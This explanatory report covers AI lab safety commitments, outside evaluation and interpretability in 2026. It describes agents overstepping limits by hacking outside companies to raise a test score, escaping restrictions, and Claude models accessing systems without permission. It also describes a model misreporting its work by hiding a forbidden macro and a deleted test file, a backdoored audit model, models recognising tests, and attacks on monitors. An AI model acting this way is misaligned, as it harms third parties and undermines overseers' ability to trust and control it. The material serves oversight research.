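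Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Anthropic might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. It cites a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

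Anthropic says the earlier versions of its policy did some good. To meet its own standard, it built filters that block content related to chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own assessment, but the filters did change how it deploys its models.

Critics disagree about how much blame Anthropic deserves. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and accepts that competition left Anthropic no choice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, complaining of a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges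 to pause.

Anthropic's argument is partly reasonable, because if one lab stopped alone, its rivals would keep training. But a pledge to pause is mostly needed when pausing would put the lab at a serious disadvantage. If the pledge lapses whenever a rival is close, it applies mainly when the lab would lose little by pausing.

For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, with OpenAI at C+, Google DeepMind at C, Meta at C− and xAI at D. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the reviewers relied largely on public material and that four companies did not answer the institute's survey. The institute is also an advocate in this debate. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October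 2025 statement on superintelligence, though this indicator does not count towards the framework grades.

The index has no separate indicator for interpretability. Reviewers considered it under "existential safety", the weakest category, in which no company scored above D+. They questioned the labs' reliance on interpretability and on monitoring chains of thought because "detection is not prevention". A lab that finds signs of deception inside a model still has to remove the deception or withhold the model, and companies have been weakening their pledges to withhold models.

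### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a new set of commitments with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). The press has used both names.

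Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four elements at length. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies and the administration met again on 3 December to set dates for the elements.

| Element | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what the developer intends), and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
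| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

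The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by requiring each signatory to hire an auditor. Wang and colleagues had complained that nobody monitored whether companies complied with the earlier commitments. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the accord's four elements requires anyone to publish the findings.

The auditor's task is also narrow. Suppose a lab's control consists of reading 1% of its agents' logs every week. An auditor can confirm that staff read that 1% and that the control is therefore working as intended, even if the unread logs record an agent breaking into another company's network. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that mostly welcomes the accord, points out that nobody has said who decides whether controls are "robust". None of the four elements refers to interpretability, so a company can monitor alignment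 with behavioural tests alone.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can have legal force if a company breaks it while telling customers otherwise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The Cato Institute therefore argues that, by making the accord public, the labs gave the government a way to punish them.

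The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it usually obtains an order first, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

FTC enforcement works best for promises that somebody can check. If a lab tells business customers in 2027 that an independent auditor examines its controls, but has let the auditor's contract lapse, the FTC can compare the claim with the contract. It would have much more trouble proving that a lab's controls were not "robust". A lab that advertises its investment in interpretability would be telling the truth even if the research explained nothing.

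The FTC would have had difficulty bringing a deception case over either of the two abandoned pledges. OpenAI's 20% pledge was specific, and the FTC could have demanded records to check it. But the agency would also have had to show that subscribers choosing a chatbot cared how much computing power a research team received. Anthropic announced its new policy openly, so customers who read it would not have been misled. Deception law can require a company to describe its policy accurately, but it generally doesn't prevent the company from adopting a weaker one.

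Enforcement also depends on the government in power. Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. But the FTC's chairman helps lead the interagency "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). The Cato Institute worries about the opposite danger, that an administration could use such vague promises to punish labs it dislikes.

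### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposes making the industry's promises binding through a self-regulatory organisation, in which companies write and enforce rules for one another. American finance has used a supervised form of this since 1934. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them from the business. Firms must join FINRA in order to trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's major rules and can reverse the minor ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

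The case for such a body is that labs may want a rule that none would follow alone. In the earlier invented example, making a model interpretable cost a lab 10 units and brought it 6, while others gained 12. Suppose there are two labs, and 5 of those 12 units go to the rival, which learns from the published methods. If both labs do the work, each has a net gain of 6 + 5 − 10 = 1 unit.

| | The rival does the work | The rival does not |
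|---|---|---|
| **The lab does the work** | 1 | −4 |
| **The lab does not** | 5 | 0 |

Each lab is 4 units better off doing nothing, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore do nothing and get 0, although each would get 1 if both did the work. If they promise to do the work, each still has a reason to break the promise. If an outside body catches and fines labs that don't do the work, doing it becomes the better choice once the expected fine exceeds 4.

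Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every large frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organisation. The Frontier Model Forum could take on that role, since every major lab except xAI already belongs to it. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and fees from the labs would pay for specialist staff at market wages. Minor changes, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect at once, though the agency could suspend them. Major rules would need the agency's approval after public comment.

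For example, a lab whose model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the organisation could suspend the model and fine the lab. If the organisation failed to act, the agency could go to court itself.

Congress would also have to protect the arrangement from antitrust law. Crowell & Moring notes that the White House accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued labs over alleged coordination to slow development.

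FINRA's record is mixed. Thomas acknowledges that it missed Bernie Madoff's fraud and that critics accuse it of secrecy and of a conflict of interest in spending the fines it collects. An AI body might have only a dozen members, which would make them easier to watch, but each would be powerful enough to pressure the organisation. Thomas relies on independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene as safeguards.

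Thomas also claims that no lab would be at a competitive disadvantage, because all would meet the same standard, but this is too optimistic about foreign competition. Congress could require any company that sells its models in the United States to join, but customers could still download an open-weight model from a foreign lab that hadn't. An organisation that required interpretability would also have to recognise systems that only appear interpretable, although staff on loan from the labs might do this better than a government inspector.

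### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, partly to restore public trust. Every member had to adopt its codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. In the early years the programme had no outside verification, and the association did not expel members for failing to comply.

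In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the programme improved their environmental performance faster than other firms. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and industry.

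Firms that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because firms can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found a similar pattern. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants whose owners had not joined.

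Deception law would probably not have fixed Responsible Care. The codes mostly concerned management practices, so a firm could truthfully say it had adopted them while its emissions stayed high. A supervised body with mandatory membership would have addressed this weakness more directly, since it could have inspected plants and punished firms that fell behind. But the study does not show that such a body would have succeeded, because it examined a programme without penalties and did not compare it with a supervised one.

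Like early Responsible Care, the White House accord followed a damaging incident, consists largely of management practices, and has no penalties. But it has required outside auditors from the start, whereas the chemical industry added outside certification only in the 2000s. There are also far fewer frontier labs than chemical companies, so a lab that does nothing is easier to spot.

The comparison is less favourable on measurement. Chemical plants release pollutants every day, and a 1986 law made them report the amounts, so researchers could see that members were falling behind. The worst harms from AI may be rare and sudden, and a lab could go years without one even if its controls were poor. The scores for AI companies are based mostly on what they publish about themselves. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of interpretability that a lab could report.

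## Pressure from employees, investors and outside evaluators in 2026

In 2026, AI labs' agents accessed real computer systems without permission in a series of accidents, each smaller than the single catastrophe that led the chemical industry to adopt Responsible Care. The worst was the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* describes four incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests run by a partner company.

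Congress passed no law in response, so the following months show how labs respond to other kinds of pressure. This evidence is imperfect because California and the European Commission were also demanding answers from them.

### Employees ask the government to act

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,134 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Automated development means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

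Managers signed the employees' statement alongside their staff, although employee pressure is usually directed at managers. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among the signatories. The statement was addressed to Washington, so a lab could support it without changing anything it did. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, saying in a reply quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

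IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the three claims behind the letter: that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that governments should therefore create the option to slow it down. It found empirical support for the first claim but only qualitative arguments for the other two. It also called "pacing" too vague to guide policy and suggested defining it as governments setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A lab that crossed a threshold would have a reason to move staff and computing power into safety work or into making existing AI more widely useful.

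No lab has adopted anything this specific. Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slower pace, but the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was letting in outside evaluators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's share prospectus as confirming that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has since promised to publish policy proposals on pace by 15 January 2027 or explain why it decided not to.

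Some employees acted alone, including the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported that month. A resignation can attract attention, but it removes a critic from where decisions are made. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Justified or not, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

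### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a lab as an employee. Anthropic pledged in September to admit such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two labs then spent weeks negotiating what the evaluators could publish.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of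 findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October, and a week later it announced terms that met many of the letter's demands. The softening came before the press revealed the dispute, so publicity probably does not explain it. The evaluators had some bargaining power because Anthropic had publicly promised embedded evaluators, few organisations can do the work, and a report from an evaluator with no control over its own findings would have convinced few people.

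NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. Withholding the architecture details matters for interpretability because it is harder to work out what a network computes without knowing how its parts fit together.

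Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted text. If Anthropic removed the evidence for an alarming conclusion, readers could still learn that METR objected.

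Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An intermediate tier offers more information and lets evaluators publish without approval. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, has also agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models, though they were still working out the terms in October.

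Anthropic compares the system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot replace them with examiners it prefers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although labs give it free access to their models. Faculty's position is more awkward. Its parent company, Accenture, and Anthropic each plan to put $1 billion into a partnership to expand independent assessment, so Accenture has a large commercial interest in staying on good terms with the lab that Faculty evaluates.

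### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six people from Apollo to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models' internals during training.

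These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. No assessor will check whether the company follows its own safety policies. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired researchers, recalled asking colleagues why evaluators were still haggling over small improvements in access after Altman had promised it.

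Apollo secured the right to describe the limits of its work. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

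Commentators disagree about why OpenAI agreed to the assessments. OpenAI linked them to the White House accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes from this that political pressure forced the company to agree. thezvi writes that nobody was forcing it. The accord did give OpenAI a public deadline of 31 December for appointing an external auditor. The company may have found it easier to meet that deadline than to keep Altman's broader promise.

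The work evaluators have published so far resembles what they were already doing. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it had been reviewing such reports since October 2025. On 22 October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had reported a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, four months before the Hugging Face attack, so labs were already admitting some outsiders. The broader access and Anthropic's promise not to veto reports are new, but Apollo's assessment will run into 2027 and has not yet produced findings.

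Outside evaluators can miss evidence when their access is brief, as METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. The two organisations stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that concern about deterring labs from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

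### What investors learned

Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, so American securities law requires it to disclose its risks to potential investors. In the draft prospectus that leaked in September, 80 of the 261 main pages concerned risks. In the public version, 93 of the 335 pages do, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had about 38 pages on risks when it listed in June.

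Anthropic warns in the draft filing that its models could resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, and that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also admits, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, that models may recognise that they are being tested, and calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This gives investors good reason to ask how Anthropic knows its models are safe.

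The page count is weak evidence of how hard investors pushed, because the law requires these warnings and a long list helps protect the company from shareholders who might later claim it misled them. thezvi thinks the filing still plays down the danger and treats alignment as a fairly ordinary business problem. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

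Investors may also push the other way, toward faster research. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice what private investors had paid, so it evidently expected a high price despite the warnings. According to thezvi, the company's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Shareholders who believe that have a reason to want faster research. Those who disagree can sell their shares but cannot easily outvote the founders, who keep control through special shares.

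OpenAI's case is more encouraging. In June it filed confidentially for its own stock market listing, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting. If safety is the reason for the wait, the incidents have delayed OpenAI's access to a large source of money.

In the Korea Times article, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposes giving investors better tools through rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under that act, managers must assess their company's internal financial controls, and many public companies must have an independent auditor check the assessment. Zhang would extend this to critical AI safety controls and have regulators examine any material weaknesses. She expects ordinary savers to care more about AI safety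 once their pensions depend on the labs' share prices.

This would be a new law, although shareholders would supply some of the pressure. Shareholders would still have too little reason to prevent some accidents, because they lose only what the company loses. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and lawsuits and lost business would cost the lab $20 billion. Preventing the accident is worth $1 billion to society but only $200 million to shareholders, so shareholders would rather take the risk if prevention costs $500 million.

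Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a serious accident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Its shareholders therefore have some interest in the safety of its rivals, which may help explain why Anthropic favours rules that bind every lab.

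### Customers and insurers

Large customers have strong bargaining power. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract. Either could have asked for evidence of safety as a condition of staying, but published accounts of the prospectus don't mention any such request.

Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. thezvi attributes this mainly to practical matters, including users' dislike of several Claude models and how impressed they were by GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions problems with how long Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use its Fable model. Anthropic's safety roadmap describes a project to change data retention for certain future models for safety reasons. If Fable's data retention is connected to that project, some customers were resisting a safety measure.

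Insurers have raised the problem of opacity more directly. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. It quoted an underwriter who called the models' outputs "too much of a black box". But a blanket exclusion doesn't reward a lab for making its model easier to understand, because customers lose their cover whichever model they use. Lower premiums for customers who use more understandable models would give labs a reason to build them, if insurers could tell which models those were.

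### Pauses and a shelved release

The labs also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI's September post "Path to Astra" gives dates for its summer pauses, and Anthropic described its own in August in "Improving our alignment and security efforts". Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters reported the shelved release.

| Lab | What it stopped | What came before | Outcome |
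|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | Ended after two weeks; announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Hugging Face attack | Restarted 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Claude's access to outside systems | Lasted several weeks; announced 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent evaded internet restrictions on 20 September | Announced by 25 September, with no end date |
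| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved in late September |

In each case the lab acted after its own models misbehaved, and Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The employees' letter asked for tools to slow development later, not for an immediate pause. The incidents alone would probably have led to most of these measures, since a lab whose agents keep breaking into other companies' systems faces lawsuits and loses control of its own experiments.

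Pressure may still have affected how long the pauses lasted and how openly the labs announced them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while California was investigating it and senators were drafting a bill, and a second public failure would have been very damaging. The dates don't show how much that mattered.

Embedded evaluation is the clearest effect of outside pressure. A lab can respond to a break-in by securing its test environment, without hosting an outside evaluator. Anthropic's offer, Altman's reply, the evaluators' letter and the White House accord came within weeks of one another, and each made it harder for a lab to refuse embedded evaluation.

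### Why few people asked for interpretability

Almost none of this pressure concerned interpretability. Employees asked for control over the pace of AI development, evaluators asked for access and the freedom to publish, and investors mostly wanted to know whether misbehaving AI agents would hurt the business.

The nature of the incidents partly explains this. Anthropic traced its four incidents to miscommunication with its testing partner and badly configured test environments, and a company can fix both without learning anything about what goes on inside Claude. Containment also works even if nobody understands the model.

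Access and containment are also easier to check than whether a lab understands its models. An outsider can verify that METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, or that OpenAI has shelved a model. If asked to show that it understands its models, a lab could respond with cosmetic interpretability.

Interpretability might also have explained only part of the Hugging Face attack, because most current methods trace a computation inside one network and the attack involved hundreds of agents exchanging messages. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that researchers lack good ways to understand what such groups are doing. His team had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow.

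The strongest argument for asking labs for interpretable systems is Anthropic's own warning that its models may recognise when they are being tested, since examining a model's internals might reveal a pretence that its outputs hide. OpenAI's decisions that autumn suggest that this argument currently has little influence. The company released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and withheld the successor only when tests showed it acting outside its authorised scope.

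Goodfire's work at OpenAI is the only new arrangement built around interpretability. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to debug and improve models, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

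## Anthropic's goal of detecting model problems with interpretability

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. No law required this, and few outsiders pressed the labs for interpretability in 2026, so the target is a good test of how far a lab will go voluntarily.

### An MRI for AI

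Amodei wants interpretability to work like a medical scan. Engineers would scan a trained model for a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). They would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment.

Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal presumably allows for a cruder method that misses more. But the essay doesn't define a "problem" or say how often a method must succeed to be reliable, so Anthropic could later claim success on several readings. Amodei also worried that researchers might not have that long, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses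 in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

In the essay, Amodei also urged Anthropic's rivals Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warned that Anthropic would try to profit from it in industries where customers need to explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending. He thought it was too early for the law to require such scans, so he was relying partly on competition to spread them.

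### From activations to features and circuits

Anthropic's researchers start with a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to store them in overlapping patterns, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

Suppose a tiny network uses two neurons to represent three concepts. "Paris" is the pattern (1, 0), "tax" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "rain" is (−0.5, −0.87). As the network reads a sentence, its neurons have the values (−1, 1.74). A researcher can learn little from the first value alone, because it is negative for both "tax" and "rain", but the two values together are exactly twice the "tax" pattern.

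In a real network nobody knows the patterns in advance, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find them. This is a second network that learns a large set of patterns and tries to rebuild each list of activations by adding a few of them together. If x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the amounts of each pattern, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

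The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises using many patterns, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without the second term, the autoencoder could also describe the example as three units of tax, one of Paris and one of rain, which add up to the same (−1, 1.74). The penalty rules out that description because it uses five units instead of two.

Researchers call the learned patterns features. They name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly, and because there are too many features for people to review, they often have an AI system do this. They can then check the name by amplifying the feature and seeing how the model's output changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

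Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, the company had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. This limits safety scans, which cannot detect a concept if researchers have not found a feature for it.

A circuit is a group of features that work together in steps. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Jack Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tested this by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Their method provided satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took hours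 of work. Anthropic's safety checks have since relied mostly on features and similar patterns, probably because circuits take too long to trace across thousands of transcripts.

### A blind audit with a planted flaw

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested whether these tools could find a hidden fault in a model. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model went on to exploit others that they had left out of this second stage.

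Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

This is good evidence that auditors need more access than a customer has, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data, including the invented documents. Amodei says some of the teams used interpretability tools productively, but the experiment does not show how they would have done with those tools alone.

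Anthropic has run further tests of this kind, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) summarises.

| Model | Planted problem | Main method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Hidden aim of exploiting reward models | Human teams with various tools | Three of four teams found it |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Odd behaviours set by instructions | Automated behavioural audit | Found 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, four versions | Subtle misalignment from realistic training | Automated behavioural audit | Rated all four worse than the normal versions |
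| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three versions | Sabotage of Anthropic | A person working with an auditing agent | Identified all three and cleared two sound models |

The researchers worked hard to make the flaw difficult to find only in the Haiku experiment. The automated audit in the next two tests is a behavioural method. The evidence that interpretability can uncover a well-hidden flaw therefore comes mostly from one small model from 2024. As of February 2026, Anthropic had not fully repeated these tests on versions of its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection.

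### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

Interpretability played a much larger part in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the company withheld from general release in April 2026 mainly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring procedure that the company had never used on this scale:

1. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
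2. They listed concepts that worried them, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and found the matching features by comparing pairs of texts with and without each concept.
3. They regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the innocent ones, for example where the model was only reading or writing a story about deception.
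5. People read the most worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, the model could not delete some files because of a bug in the training exercise, so it emptied them instead. A feature the researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active at the time. The files were harmless, but Anthropic worried that rewarding the model here could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. The company fixed some of the training problems it found this way, so the monitoring did change the model. But it did not reward or punish the model for the features themselves, which might have taught the model to suppress them while continuing the behaviour.

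The researchers also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. In one exercise, the model used macros although the rules forbade them, then added a non-functional line of code stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the verbaliser described the line as a trick to mislead one. In another exercise, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and left this out of its report. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to grading at about 10% of the positions in the transcript, though the sparse autoencoder showed no sign of it. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn the relevant feature.

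A careful reader of these transcripts could have found the false statement and the deleted file without looking inside the model. Internal analysis added evidence about the reasons for both, which helps distinguish cheating from a mistake.

More importantly, the verbaliser indicated that the model represented its situation as a test in about 29% of conversations in Anthropic's main behavioural test suite, usually without writing this down. In ordinary coding work inside the company, it found signs of this in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. When researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being tested and reran the behavioural tests, an early version of the model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

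No behavioural test could have produced this result, because a tester cannot stop a model from suspecting a test just by asking it to. The result also provides an estimate of how much better the model's behaviour looks in tests than it really is, but that estimate may not hold for the worst cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later risk report, thezvi (2026) argues that awareness of being tested would undermine the assessment far more if the model were dangerously misaligned.

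### What the scans did not catch

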